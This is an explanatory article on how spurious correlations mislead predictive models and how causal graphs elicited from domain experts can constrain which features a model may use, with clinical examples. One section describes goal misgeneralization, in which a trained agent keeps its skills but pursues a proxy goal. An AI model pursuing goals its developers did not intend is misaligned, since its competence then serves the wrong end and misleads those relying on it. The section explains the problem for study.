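# Using domain experts' causal knowledge to stop models relying on the wrong signals

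## Why a model can be accurate for the wrong reason

A machine-learning model learns to predict a target, such as whether a patient will survive, from features such as age, blood pressure and medical history. Training adjusts the model until its predictions match past examples. A feature that helps with those examples can stop helping once the model is in use, and it is often impossible to tell this from the examples alone. Domain experts, who know the subject but not necessarily machine learning, can often anticipate this problem because they know what causes what. Researchers study how to collect this causal knowledge and make models consistent with it.

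*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the usual example, a pneumonia project from the mid-1990s. The project compared methods for predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks did best, and on one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, which uses a weighted sum of the features. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died above a randomly chosen survivor; guessing gives 0.5.) But one of the less accurate methods produced rules that people could read, and one of those rules assigned patients with a history of asthma a lower risk of dying from pneumonia.

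Asthmatic patients with pneumonia did die less often than other patients, because hospitals usually put them straight into intensive care and the care worked well. Caruana (2017) added in a later talk that people with asthma also tend to seek help sooner. Outside hospital, their risk of dying is much higher than average. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to admit could have sent asthmatic patients home without the care that had lowered their death rate.

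The project chose logistic regression over the neural networks. Its researchers could have fixed the asthma problem, for instance by deleting the feature, but they worried that the network might well contain other such patterns, which nobody could find because the network wasn't readable. Caruana and colleagues later found some support for this worry when they fitted a readable model to 14,199 of the project's patients. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, and so did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, probably for the same reason, they suspect. They credit two physicians with help on the data and the model.

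In *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025) estimated the size of these effects in pneumonia records from 1989. After adjustment for the other recorded risk factors, the odds of death were 20% lower with a history of asthma, 18% lower with chronic lung disease and more than 30% lower with a history of chest pain. The type of model made little difference to the estimates. Such records show what the researchers call "effective" risk, which is the underlying risk combined with the effect of treatment.

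### Why more records would not have helped

Hospital records let a model estimate

P(death | asthma, usual care),

while the admission decision turns on

P(death | asthma, sent home).

Data from ten times as many patients would give a more precise estimate of asthmatic patients' risk under usual care, but it would not show their risk if they were sent home. *From algorithms to action* notes that outcome models in general make predictions that hold only as long as doctors keep choosing treatments as they did in the past. To estimate the risk of sending asthmatic patients home directly, a hospital would have to send some home at random, and Caruana and colleagues note that experimenting with care in this way is usually unethical.

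A clinician can supply the missing explanation without an experiment. She knows that asthma makes a lung infection more dangerous and that her hospital sends such patients to intensive care. The pneumonia data the models learned from lacked this explanation because none of its 46 features records intensive care.

Checking accuracy after the model goes live may not expose the error either. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical cancer centre that has been giving palliative radiotherapy to everyone and wants to cut back. The centre decides to treat only the patients with the longest predicted survival, using a model that predicts survival from how fast the tumour grows. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner on average, so they lose the treatment, even though their tumours respond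 better to radiotherapy. Without it they die even sooner, and the survival gap between them and patients with slow-growing tumours widens. As a result, the model separates survivors from non-survivors better than it did before the centre used it.

### Cause, effect or common cause

Asthma in the admission model is a *spurious feature*, meaning that it predicts the target in the training data but a model should not rely on it, because the link can fail to hold elsewhere. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) traces such links to two origins, using the example of sorting photographs into land birds and water birds. Some links exist in the world, as when the background predicts the bird because water birds spend more time on water. Others come from how someone gathered the data, as when a photographer's signature appears only on the water-bird pictures.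 Whether a feature is spurious also depends on the model's purpose. If its users wanted to sort the same photographs by habitat, the water would be the relevant feature and the plumage the spurious one.

Links break under *distribution shift*, a difference between the data a model trained on and the data it meets in use. In medicine this is ordinary. *Generalizability challenges of mortality risk prediction models* compared records across hospitals and found that the hospital affected, directly or through other variables, the distribution of all fourteen features and of the outcome as well. (An algorithm estimated those effects from the data.)

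Drawing a *causal graph* helps to work out which links are fragile. This is a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects, and no loops. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2020) gives a usable test for an arrow: A is a direct cause of B if forcing A to different values changes the likelihood of B while everything else stays fixed. The graph below adds age and grey hair to two examples about Alzheimer's disease from *Directed acyclic graphs and causal thinking in clinical risk prediction modeling* (Piccininni, Konigorski and colleagues, 2020).

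```
APOE ε4 gene ──→ Alzheimer's disease ──→ high tau protein
                         ↑
                        age ──→ grey hair
```

The gene variant APOE ε4 is a cause of Alzheimer's disease. A high level of tau protein in the spinal fluid is an effect of the disease, which makes it an *anti-causal feature*, like a symptom. Grey hair is neither a cause nor an effect of Alzheimer's, but age makes both more common. All three features would help predict Alzheimer's in a sample of adults of mixed ages.

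The gene variant, tau and grey hair would not predict Alzheimer's equally well in a new population. Piccininni and colleagues assume that the mechanism turning a cause into an effect does not depend on how common the cause is. If the gene variant is rarer in a second population, there is therefore no reason to expect a different risk among its carriers. But the risk among people with high tau does depend on how common the disease is. Suppose that everywhere 80% of people with the disease have high tau and 20% of people without it do. In a memory clinic where half the patients have the disease, a patient with high tau has an 80% chance of having Alzheimer's. Where one person in ten has the disease, the chance is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18), or about 31%. A model fitted in the clinic would overstate that risk more than twofold, even though the biology is the same in both places. Grey hair is even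 less reliable, because a fashion for hair dye would break its link with Alzheimer's even if the disease itself did not change.

Whether a feature is a cause or an effect of the outcome does not settle whether a model can safely rely on it. Kilbertus, Parascandolo and Schölkopf (2018), in *Generalization in anti-causal learning*, hold that most machine-learning tasks infer causes from effects. A diagnostic model, for example, would have little to work with if it could not use the effects of disease. Asthma is a cause of death from pneumonia. It raises the risk directly, but it also lowers the risk by leading to intensive care. Asthma misleads the model because this second effect depends on the decision that the model was supposed to change.

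Correlations alone don't show which variable causes which. Castro and colleagues give the example of skin-lesion photographs. If the label comes from a biopsy, it records the disease that caused the lesion's appearance, so the task is anti-causal. If a doctor assigned the label by looking at the picture, the image caused the label, since editing the image could have changed it. The pictures may be the same in both datasets, so telling the two cases apart requires knowing how the labels were assigned.

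### When many models fit

In the pneumonia records, the harmful pattern improves the fit, so a method that minimises error is likely to learn it. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reproduces this conflict in a simulation where the causal feature was chosen in advance. A shape feature determined the label, while a colour feature agreed with the label in 98% of training examples but only 2% of test examples. Standard training gave close to 99% accuracy on the training data and 14% on the test data, while a model restricted to shape scored about 85% on both. Judged on the training data alone, the restriction seems like a mistake because it lowers accuracy by about 14 points. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a related trade-off, which implies that relying on a spurious correlation can improve performance on data like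 the training data.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, distinguish this conflict from *underspecification*, in which many models do equally well on the training data and on new data of the same kind, yet behave differently in other settings. A good model may exist that is just as accurate as the others, but nothing in the training procedure favors it, so which model results depends on accidents such as the random numbers used at the start of training.

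The simplest example from D'Amour and colleagues is an epidemic. In the standard model, β is the rate at which infected people transmit the disease and D is the average number of days they stay infectious. Early on, when nearly everyone is still susceptible, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only that difference, not β or D individually. For example, β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2 both give growth of 0.2 a day and the same early curve. But the first epidemic peaks with about 30% of the population infected at once, and the second with less than 5%. D'Amour and colleagues show pairs whose predicted peaks differ by orders of magnitude. Epidemiologists address this with outside knowledge, such as studies of the virus in patients, which inform D, and surveys of who meets whom, which inform β.

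The same thing happens with real data. Anyone building a genetic risk score has to choose among variants so strongly correlated that swapping one for another barely changes the fit. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 scores for eye pressure from predominantly British participants in UK Biobank, each with a different choice of variants. The scores did about equally well on other British participants, but their performance varied far more on non-British ones. The rank correlation between performance in the two groups was 0.135, so how well a score did on British participants barely predicted how well it did on non-British ones.

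What a larger model learns may depend less on its random seed. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that the predictions of larger language models trained with different seeds became more alike again late in training, while those of smaller models never did. But models can agree and still be wrong, as when several types of model trained on the pneumonia records all treated asthma as a sign of lower risk.

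The choice therefore has to be based on something outside the data. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) concludes that all but the simplest tasks are underspecified to some extent, and that reliable methods need extra information specific to the task. Data from several hospitals can provide some of it. An expert's account of the domain can too, and is sometimes the only source, such as when the data needed to settle the choice would be unethical to collect. D'Amour and colleagues suggest that where the data underspecify the model, the right constraint need not reduce accuracy on familiar data. But where the spurious feature carries predictive information that no other feature does, as colour does in the simulation, correcting the model means losing some accuracy on that data.

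### The mouse and the corner

A similar problem arises for agents, systems that learn by trial and error to take actions that earn reward. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) describe a simulated mouse that learns to find cheese in a maze. During training the cheese is usually in the top-left corner, so going to the corner earns nearly as much reward as going to the cheese. Going to the corner is a *proxy goal*, one that leads to the same behaviour as the intended goal in most training situations but not in some others. A mouse that has learned this proxy goal will run competently to an empty corner when the cheese is elsewhere in a new maze. This is called *goal misgeneralization*, when a trained system stays competent in new situations but pursues a proxy goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) had already observed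 it in a trained agent in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

Much like colour in the shape-and-colour simulation, the corner went along with success in training, and training gave the mouse little or no reason to stop relying on it. The reward was correct, so this differs from goal misspecification, where developers reward the wrong thing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats the two as different ways for a model to end up with goals its developers did not intend.

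Unlike a classifier that relies on an ordinary spurious feature, an agent that has learned the wrong goal can show that its skills survived the shift. A classifier that relied on colour gives wrong answers when the colours change, and Langosco and colleagues point out that for classifiers it is hard to separate a loss of skill from a change of aim. The distinction is clearer in an agent. The mouse still finds its way through the maze quickly and avoids the dead ends, but it goes to the wrong place. An incompetent agent causes accidents, whereas one with its skills intact can use them to reach arbitrarily bad states. None of this requires the mouse to want anything. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines the term by behaviour. The system must still be capable of the intended task, but its behaviour must fit some other task instead. This definition covers any learning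 system, including language models.

### From an expert's knowledge to a model

Using expert knowledge takes four steps. The first is to elicit it, by asking experts how the variables affect one another or by showing them what a model has learned and asking what looks wrong. Experiments often skip this step and use the researchers, paid crowdworkers or another model in place of experts, which limits what the results can show about clinicians or other practitioners.

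The second step is to restrict the model by turning the answer into a definite rule, for example that a history of asthma may not lower the predicted risk. Someone then has to enforce the rule. They might leave the feature out, penalise the model during training whenever its output depends on that feature, or, if the model is readable, have clinicians edit the risk curve by hand.

The last step is to test whether the restriction worked. A model trained without the asthma column can still rate many of the same patients as low-risk, because the pneumonia data also include wheezing and chronic lung disease, which could partly stand in for a history of asthma.

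## Drawing a causal graph with domain experts

Experts rarely have their causal knowledge written down in a form modellers can use. Drawing a causal graph with them is a thorough way to collect it, because they have to consider every pair of variables. Leaving out an arrow is a stronger claim than drawing one. For example, leaving out the arrow from age to death means that age has no direct effect on death, whereas including it allows an effect of any size.

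Researchers often draw these graphs without domain experts. *Construction and Application of Directed Acyclic Graphs in Leading Medical Journals* examined 72 graphs and found that researchers reported involving experts in only 11. For 50, they did not say what evidence supported the arrows. Advice on working with experts therefore comes from a fairly small number of projects, mostly in health.

### Deciding what the graph is for

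The first step is to specify the prediction target and the setting, because the correct arrows depend on them. For example, if a hospital sends asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, its graph needs an arrow from asthma to intensive care, which a graph of patients treated at home would not need.

In *Causal knowledge engineering*, Mascaro, Wu and colleagues (2024) describe drawing graphs of COVID-19 with medical experts between March and July 2020. They began every group workshop by reviewing a short statement of purpose, which listed three uses: predicting how hospital patients would fare, monitoring confirmed cases at home, and diagnosis by general practitioners. For the graph of the respiratory system, they then fixed two end points, the virus entering the nasopharynx (the space behind the nose) and multi-organ failure. This made it easy to see that they could leave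 out variables that played no part in getting from one to the other.

Correctness alone does not determine how much detail a causal graph should include, because a single arrow from infection to organ failure can be as correct as a chain of twenty steps. Mascaro and colleagues suggest basing this choice on where someone might intervene. For example, a drug that protects the lungs would justify a separate variable for lung infection.

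Experts next list the variables, including ones that nobody has recorded. Rodrigues, Kreif and colleagues (2022), in *Reflection on modern methods*, advise experts to ignore what data are available at this stage. A list made only from the features in the pneumonia records would have left out intensive care. The paper also advises experts to be specific, for example by writing "years of schooling" instead of "education".

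### Asking about each pair

The simplest way to find the arrows is to go through the variables two at a time. With n variables there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. *Use of directed acyclic graphs (DAGs) to identify confounders* reviewed the graphs available for 144 health research articles and found a median of 12 variables, or 66 pairs. An expert who spent two minutes on each pair would need 2 hours and 12 minutes. The largest graph had 28 variables, or 378 pairs.

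Rodrigues and colleagues ran out of time in a 2.5-hour online workshop about written online consultations in English general practice. The 20 participants included patients, clinic staff, researchers, health service commissioners and people from industry. The plan was to start with an arrow between every pair of variables and ask which ones could be removed. But the groups spent most of the time looking for *confounders*, which are common causes of the intervention and the outcome, and the researchers had to complete the arrows afterwards.

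Asking about one pair of variables at a time also produces errors, even when the expert knows everything. In *Causal Order*, Vashishtha, Reddy and colleagues (2025) give the example of smoking, which damages the lungs, which in turn leads to respiratory disease. A lung specialist asked whether smoking causes respiratory disease will correctly say yes, but if the graph also includes lung damage, an arrow straight from smoking to disease is wrong. Vashishtha and colleagues prove that a perfect expert who hears about only two variables at a time will add a false arrow for every purely indirect effect. In a chain of 12 variables where each directly affects only the next, she would say yes to all 66 pairs, although only 11 of the arrows belong in the graph.

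It is better to tell experts what else to hold fixed when asking them about an arrow. Eyre, House and colleagues (2021) did this in *Bayesian belief network modelling of household food security in rural South Africa*, with residents of the study area who served on a community advisory group. The researchers had already used a literature search to put 15 variables in causal order, with food security last. For each variable, the experts imagined a household for which they knew all the earlier variables except one. They then considered whether also learning that one would change what they expected the later variable to be. If it would not, there was no direct arrow between the two.

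The question fixes only earlier variables because holding a common effect fixed makes its causes look related. Suppose that asthma and pneumonia both cause coughing but are otherwise unrelated. Among patients with a cough, pneumonia is more likely in those without asthma. A question that fixed the cough would therefore lead a doctor to draw an arrow between asthma and pneumonia that does not exist.

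The examples below apply this advice and the workshop questions of Rodrigues and colleagues.

| Question to avoid | Better question |
|---|---|
| Is asthma linked to dying of pneumonia? | If two patients had the same illness and the same care, but only one had asthma, would their risks differ? |
| Does smoking cause respiratory disease? | If you already knew how damaged a patient's lungs were, would it still matter whether he smoked? |
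| Which of these columns affect survival? | What decides who gets intensive care, whether or not anyone records it? |
| Should we draw an arrow here? | How confident are you that these two are not causally related? |

The last question requires experts to justify leaving out an arrow. Otherwise it is hard to tell later whether the group ruled the arrow out or never considered it.

### Asking for less than a full graph

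Vashishtha and colleagues recommend asking for a *causal order* instead, a list in which every cause comes before its effects. Smoking comes before respiratory disease whether or not lung damage is on the list, so indirect effects are no longer a problem. An order can also be quicker to collect. If an expert can say which of any two variables comes first in time, she can place each new variable by comparing it with the middle of the list so far, then with the middle of the remaining half, and so on. For 12 variables, this takes at most 33 comparisons, half as many as comparing every pair.

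The order leaves only one possible direction for each arrow, but it does not show which arrows exist. *Causal discovery* algorithms, which infer causal graphs from patterns in data, can help identify them.

A mistake in the order is hard to correct later, though. All the graphs Eyre and colleagues built predicted that gathering more wild food would make a household less food secure. They suspected the arrow should run the other way, since people may forage because they are short of food. But the researchers had put food security last in the order, which ruled out that arrow before the experts answered any questions.

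Another option is to ask experts about ancestry, meaning whether one variable affects another, either directly or through other variables. *Expert-Aided Causal Discovery of Ancestral Graphs* (2023) does this and allows for wrong answers, as long as the expert is right more often than not. Each answer makes the graphs that agree with it more probable without excluding the rest. *Causal Preference Elicitation* (2026) also allows for wrong answers, and it picks the question that should narrow down the possible graphs the most, so the expert may not have to assess every pair of variables.

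Vashishtha and colleagues also tried asking about three variables at a time, without allowing the arrows among them to form a loop. Each pair comes up several times, each time with a different third variable, and a majority vote settles the answer for that pair. They tested this on 15 people with undergraduate-level training in science or engineering, who were not experts in the subjects of the graphs. On four small benchmark graphs, asking about pairs produced loops in two graphs, while asking about triplets produced none. The average number of wrong arrows fell from 4.67 to 1.67 on one graph but only from 11.67 to 11.33 on another. The comparison somewhat favours the triplets, because the researchers settled tied votes by looking up the true answer. The method also takes more work, since 12 variables make 220 triplets, which is a lot to ask of a busy clinician.

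### Combining several experts

A graph drawn by one expert reflects only that person's experience, so most projects use several experts. Mascaro and colleagues suggest at least three for each graph. They think four to six will often cover the subject well, and advise inviting a couple more because some will drop out.

The simplest way to combine experts' knowledge is to question them separately and merge the results. *Central venous catheter infections* describes interviews of about 45 minutes with individual clinicians, followed by a joint workshop. *Building causal models in pain research* reconciled three graphs, one made from the literature, one with researchers and one with people who have chronic pain. Separate graphs show where people disagree, but someone has to decide how to handle the disagreements. Keeping every arrow can fail, since one expert may draw an arrow from A to B and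 another from B to A.

Group discussion can resolve such conflicts, but people defer to senior colleagues or stick too closely to the first suggestion. In the *Delphi* method, experts answer separately, see an anonymous summary of the group's answers, and then revise their own over several rounds. This reduces the pressure to agree with a senior colleague but takes longer.

To build the COVID-19 graphs in *Modeling COVID-19 disease processes by remote elicitation of causal Bayesian networks*, Mascaro, Wu and colleagues (2023) considered software that supports a strict Delphi process, but chose video calls led by a modeller to save the experts' time. They then checked the results in one-to-one meetings with existing and new experts. Even so, 35 experts contributed 126 hours. *Urinary tract infections in children* also did not use a full Delphi process, because many of the links were uncontroversial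 and concerned events in a clear time sequence.

More formal protocols for expert judgement mostly deal with numbers. An interviewer might ask each expert for a lowest, highest and best estimate of a probability and then combine the answers, sometimes giving more weight to experts who did well on test questions with known answers. Weighting experts this way is harder for arrows, because few causal questions in a new domain have known answers. Mascaro and colleagues asked mainly about the arrows and left the probabilities to be estimated from later datasets.

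There is little evidence on which approach gives the most accurate graphs. In *Synthesizing Subject-matter Expertise for Variable Selection in Causal Effect Estimation*, Debertin, Jurado Vélez and colleagues (2024) compared several approaches using data from the Coronary Drug Project trial, and noted that applied research was limited.

### How much the graphs differ

Rodrigues and colleagues provide one of the few direct comparisons between a graph drawn in a workshop and one drawn from published studies. One workshop group drew a graph of how online consultation affects the use of hospital services, and the research team drew its own from the literature. Together they named 15 confounders, seven of which appeared in both graphs. The researchers alone named six, including the patient's gender and the clinician's experience. The workshop group alone named the other two, the patient's level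 of English and digital literacy. The final graph included all 15.

In South Africa, Eyre and colleagues asked a second panel from the same advisory group to check 34 consequences of the first panel's graph. The second panel rejected 11 and left two unanswered. For example, it disagreed with the first panel's view that the gender of the head of a household affected none of the other variables. The researchers chose these consequences because they seemed counterintuitive, so the two panels probably agreed more often about the graph as a whole.

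Some of the second panel's objections involved people's attitudes, which were not among the 15 variables because the researchers had included only what the local survey measured. The panel said that age and education shape these attitudes, which in turn affect whether people farm, forage or claim welfare.

Agreement probably depends on how well people understand the subject. The COVID-19 experts largely agreed about what was established at the time, except about the immune system. But most of them had little experience treating the disease and were interpreting the same literature, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the same number of independent observations would be.

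### Testing the graph against data

A causal graph implies that some variables are independent once others are known, and data can contradict this. If A affects C only through B, then A and C should be unrelated among cases with the same value of B. The same holds if B is a common cause of A and C and nothing else connects them. If B is a common effect, as with the cough, A and C should be unrelated until someone holds B fixed. The general rule for reading such independences off a graph is called *d-separation*.

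Kling (2024), in *Co-Developing Causal Graphs with Domain Experts Guided by Weighted FDR-Adjusted p-values*, uses a simulated wind farm that makes a convenient example. These are its main arrows:

```
sea temperature ←── winter ──→ wind speed ──→ rotor speed ──→ energy yield
                                   │               │
                                   └───→ noise ←───┘
```

Winter is the only connection between sea temperature and wind speed. The relationships are linear, so the correlation between the two should equal the product of their correlations with winter, −0.92 × 0.67 = −0.62, which matches the simulated data. If nobody had listed winter, the graph would have implied a correlation of zero, and the test would have failed. The failure would not have shown whether to add an arrow or a common cause, but someone who knows the sea would probably think of the season.

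Suppose the expert forgets the arrow from wind speed to noise. The remaining graph implies that wind speed and noise are unrelated at any given rotor speed. But in the simulation, their correlation is about −0.44 when rotor speed is held fixed, so the graph is missing either an arrow between them or a common cause. The error would be much harder to see from their overall correlation, which is −0.93 in the data and about −0.90 under the faulty graph.

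Kling's method has eight steps. The expert and the modeller choose the outcomes, list possible causes, gather data and calculate how each pair of variables correlates. They then choose a direction for each link, and the expert scores it from 0 (not possible) to 3 (known). The modeller fits the graph to the data and checks whether it reproduces the observed correlations. The expert and the modeller then revise the graph until both are satisfied.

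Two details make the checks more informative. With 66 tests at the usual 5% threshold, about three would give false alarms even if there was nothing to find, so Kling adjusts the results for the number of tests and weights them by the expert's scores. An ordinary test can also make a poor graph look acceptable just because there are too few data to reject it. Kling therefore starts from the assumption that the graph is wrong by at least some margin δ,

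|correlation implied by the graph − correlation in the data| ≥ δ,

and accepts a link only if the data give evidence against this.

Kling's demonstration used 20,000 simulated observations and an invented expert. The expert was sure that bearing wear affects rotor speed, which is false in the simulation, and the first round showed an effect of practically zero. Wear does slightly reduce energy yield in the simulation, but the effect is so small relative to the random variation that the correlation between them was only −0.01. The example shows how the process can correct a confident mistake, but not how a real engineer would respond to being corrected.

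Ankan and Textor (2025) divide the work differently in *Expert-In-The-Loop Causal Discovery*. Their method uses independence tests to find pairs of variables where an arrow seems to be missing or unnecessary, and ranks the missing arrows by how much they would improve the fit. The expert then gives the direction of each new arrow. This is a sensible use of the expert's time because data often can't determine the direction. For example, A → B → C and A ← B ← C imply the same independences.

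In simulations, the method began to outperform purely data-driven algorithms once at least two out of three new arrows pointed the right way. Tossing a coin would get one in two right, so the expert does not have to be especially reliable. Ankan and Textor used a language model as the expert in their working example, so it does not show whether clinicians would do that well.

People can also test a graph when there are no suitable data, as the second panel did in South Africa. The first panel's graph implied over 8,000 independences, and the researchers had to cut these to 34 that people could reasonably judge.

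Eyre and colleagues also compared the first panel's graph with one that an algorithm learned from 11,739 households, and with a third that combined the two. They measured the error in predicted probabilities with the Brier score, which was highest for the experts' graph, at 0.132. The data-driven graph scored 0.0851 and the combined graph 0.0846, so the experts added very little to prediction. But the combined graph was the only one that did not imply that more employment or education would make households less food secure. That fits earlier research better, although Eyre and colleagues regard it as only indirect evidence that the arrows are right.

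### Language models in place of experts

A language model can answer hundreds of causal questions for far less than an expert would cost, and most recent work on eliciting graphs has tried this. Vashishtha and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now well outdated, on graphs built by human experts. On a graph of 20 variables, asking about one pair at a time gave 177 errors and more than 3,000 loops with GPT-3.5, and 148 errors and more than 10,000 loops with GPT-4. Asking GPT-3.5 about three variables at a time, with GPT-4 settling ties, gave 28 errors and no loops. Newer models may well do better, but even a perfect expert would confuse direct and indirect effects if the question left out the other variables.

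One of the test graphs was the respiratory graph that the COVID-19 experts had drawn. With triplets, GPT-3.5 produced an order consistent with every arrow in it, but still made 30 errors in the arrows. This supports asking language models for an order rather than a full graph. The order also often helped causal discovery algorithms. With it, the number of true arrows that one algorithm's order reversed fell from 10.4 to 5 on a less well-known medical dataset with 250 records. On the 20-variable graph with 250 records, however, the errors rose slightly, from 3 to 3.5.

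A language model may only be repeating what people have published. If a benchmark graph was in its training data, a high score reflects memory and is weak evidence of how the model would do on a new problem. A claim that is common in the literature but wrong could also end up in the graph, and asking the same model again would not be an independent check. Vashishtha and colleagues acknowledge that memorisation may have affected their results on popular benchmarks, so they added less familiar medical graphs. They do not expect language models to be useful for completely new variables and relationships. *Sequential Causal Discovery with Noisy Language Model Priors* adds that models make things up and contradict themselves.

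One response is to treat the experts' answers as guesses and check them against the data. In *From Guess2Graph* (2025), an algorithm uses guesses from a person or a language model to order its statistical tests, but still uses the test results to determine which arrows to keep. *Learning to Defer for Causal Discovery with Imperfect Experts* (2025) estimates how likely each recommendation is to be correct before combining it with the data, because an expert's reliability can vary from question to question. In *Causal Ensemble Agent* (2026), the "experts" are causal discovery algorithms. A language model rates from 0 to 10 how much to trust each algorithm on a particular link, and is instructed to consider whether another variable might explain the connection.

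Repeating the literature can be useful, too. The COVID-19 experts spent much of their time interpreting published research, and in the online consultation study, the researchers' literature search found six confounders that the workshop group had missed. A language model could plausibly search and interpret the literature, but it is less likely to supply unpublished knowledge. For example, the South African panel said that access to water does not affect whether local households grow crops, because people there rely on rain. Data can't fill such a gap if nobody recorded the relevant variable, so the modeller still has to ask someone who knows the area.

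## Choosing the permitted features from the graph

A causal graph shows what affects what, but not which of those effects will be the same wherever people use the model. Experts have to add that information by marking the arrows that could change. A modeller can then work out the *permitted features*, which are the features that the model may use according to the experts' account of the domain.

### Marking what could change

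*Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria, 2018) uses a *selection diagram* to choose the permitted features. This is a causal graph with an extra node, S, which stands for differences between settings. S has an arrow into each variable that may respond differently to its direct causes in another hospital or year.

Their example is a tool that diagnoses lung cancer from chest pain and aspirin use. Lung cancer causes chest pain, and aspirin relieves it. Smoking raises the risk of both lung cancer and heart disease, so doctors prescribe aspirin to smokers. The data do not include smoking status. The effects of cancer and aspirin on pain should be the same in every hospital, but prescribing habits vary, so S points to aspirin.

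```
S ──→ aspirin ←── smoking ──→ lung cancer
         │      (unrecorded)       │
         └─────→ chest pain ←──────┘
```

A set of features is *stable* if patients with the same values for those features have the same chance of lung cancer in every hospital. The modeller can check this with d-separation, by testing whether conditioning on the features blocks every path between S and lung cancer in the graph.

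S often points to treatments. *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability* gives the example of a heart disease model trained at several centres, where age and family history should work in much the same way at every centre but statin prescribing may not.

Bellamy, Hernán and Beam (2022), in *A structural characterization of shortcut features for prediction*, apply similar reasoning to one feature at a time. They call a feature a *shortcut* if at least one path linking it to the target in training is missing where people will use the model. In their example, a model learns to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays from four hospitals. Some of the hospitals treat more COVID-19 patients than others, and each prints its own watermark on its images. COVID-19 clouds the lungs, and it also affects the watermark by influencing which hospital a patient goes to. Both are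 effects of the disease, but only the link between COVID-19 and cloudy lungs will exist at a fifth hospital. Bellamy and colleagues also draw graphs in which the shortcut causes the target or shares a common cause with it.

They argue that only causal knowledge can separate the watermark from the cloudy lungs, since both predict the disease in training. Data from more hospitals can help too, but only if those hospitals differ in the ways that will matter later. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two training settings differ only in one cause of the target. Every set of features that includes this cause passes the test for stability, even if it also includes a symptom that will change in the next setting.

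The simplest way to fix a shortcut is to remove it, for example by cropping the watermark out of the X-rays. This is harder when the feature has no clear boundary. Scanners from different manufacturers leave invisible traces in an image, so an expert who knows about the problem still cannot point to the part to remove.

Sometimes the modeller has to add a feature instead. If patients at one site are older than those at another, and age changes how a scan looks, then the site affects the scan through age. Castro and colleagues suggest giving the model the patient's age alongside the image, which blocks that path.

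### Correcting for a feature instead of dropping it

In the lung cancer example, dropping features until the rest are stable leaves no features, so the model can only give every patient the average risk. Aspirin use depends on both smoking and the hospital's prescribing policy, so conditioning on it links the hospital to smoking, and therefore to cancer. Aspirin affects chest pain, so conditioning on chest pain has the same result.

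Subbaswamy and colleagues propose *graph surgery*, which removes the unreliable mechanism from the calculation but keeps the feature. They imagine that someone had assigned each patient the aspirin use they actually had, without regard to smoking. This deletes every arrow into aspirin, including the one from S. The prediction becomes

P(cancer | pain, do(aspirin)) ∝ P(cancer) × P(pain | cancer, aspirin),

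where "do" marks a value that someone set rather than observed. An ordinary model would in effect use P(cancer | aspirin) in place of P(cancer), and that quantity depends on which patients get aspirin.

Some invented numbers show the difference. Suppose that 10% of patients at the training hospital have lung cancer, but 20% of those on aspirin do, because more of them smoke. Suppose also that among patients on aspirin, 60% of those with cancer and 90% of those without it have no chest pain. For a patient on aspirin who has no pain, the ordinary model gives

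0.2 × 0.6 / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 14%,

and surgery gives

0.1 × 0.6 / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.9) ≈ 7%.

At a hospital that prescribes aspirin without regard to smoking, the correct risk is 7%, and the ordinary model predicts twice that. At the training hospital, the correct risk is 14%, so surgery is less accurate there than the ordinary model.

Aspirin still affects the corrected prediction, because the absence of pain is weaker evidence against cancer in someone who takes a painkiller. If, among patients who do not take aspirin, 20% of those with cancer and 80% of those without it are free of pain, then a patient with neither aspirin nor pain has about a 3% risk of cancer.

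Unrecorded common causes can make a corrected prediction impossible to calculate from the data. The algorithm therefore tries every subset of the features that S does not point to, keeps the predictions it can calculate, and picks the one with the lowest error on held-out training data. Subbaswamy and colleagues prove that the method works whenever dropping features works, and in some cases when it does not. The method can also help when the mechanism behind the target changes, although no choice of features is stable in that case. In the example, the model would then rely only on P(pain | cancer, aspirin).

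Surgery was tested in simulations based on the lung cancer graph, with ten training settings. As the prescribing policy moved away from those settings, ordinary regression's error rose quickly while surgery's stayed level, and surgery did better than dropping the features. Close to the training settings, however, ordinary regression was the most accurate.

Surgery had mixed results on real data. Subbaswamy and colleagues predicted hourly bicycle rentals in one season from data on the other three, using a graph they had drawn themselves. Surgery had the lowest error of four methods in three of eight tests. In another test, its error was 54.8, compared with 47.7 for ordinary regression. Nobody knows the true graph, so it is hard to tell whether the weak results come from the method or from errors in the graph.

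### The case for using only direct causes

A simpler rule is to permit only the target's direct causes, so that experts don't have to predict which of the other arrows will change. The rule assumes that the mechanism by which the direct causes produce the target stays the same when other parts of the system change. Patients may be older in the next hospital, or doctors there may measure symptoms differently, but the same direct causes should still produce the same risk. An effect of the target may not remain a reliable predictor, because the mechanism that produces the effect may change.

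Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, set out the formal version. If the features can undergo arbitrarily large interventions, a model that uses the true causal relationship has the smallest possible worst-case error. This requires two assumptions:

- The data include all the target's direct causes.
- The mechanism that produces the target does not change.

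The pneumonia records violate the first assumption because they leave out intensive care. A rule that permits direct causes would therefore have kept asthma, and the model would still have made the error.

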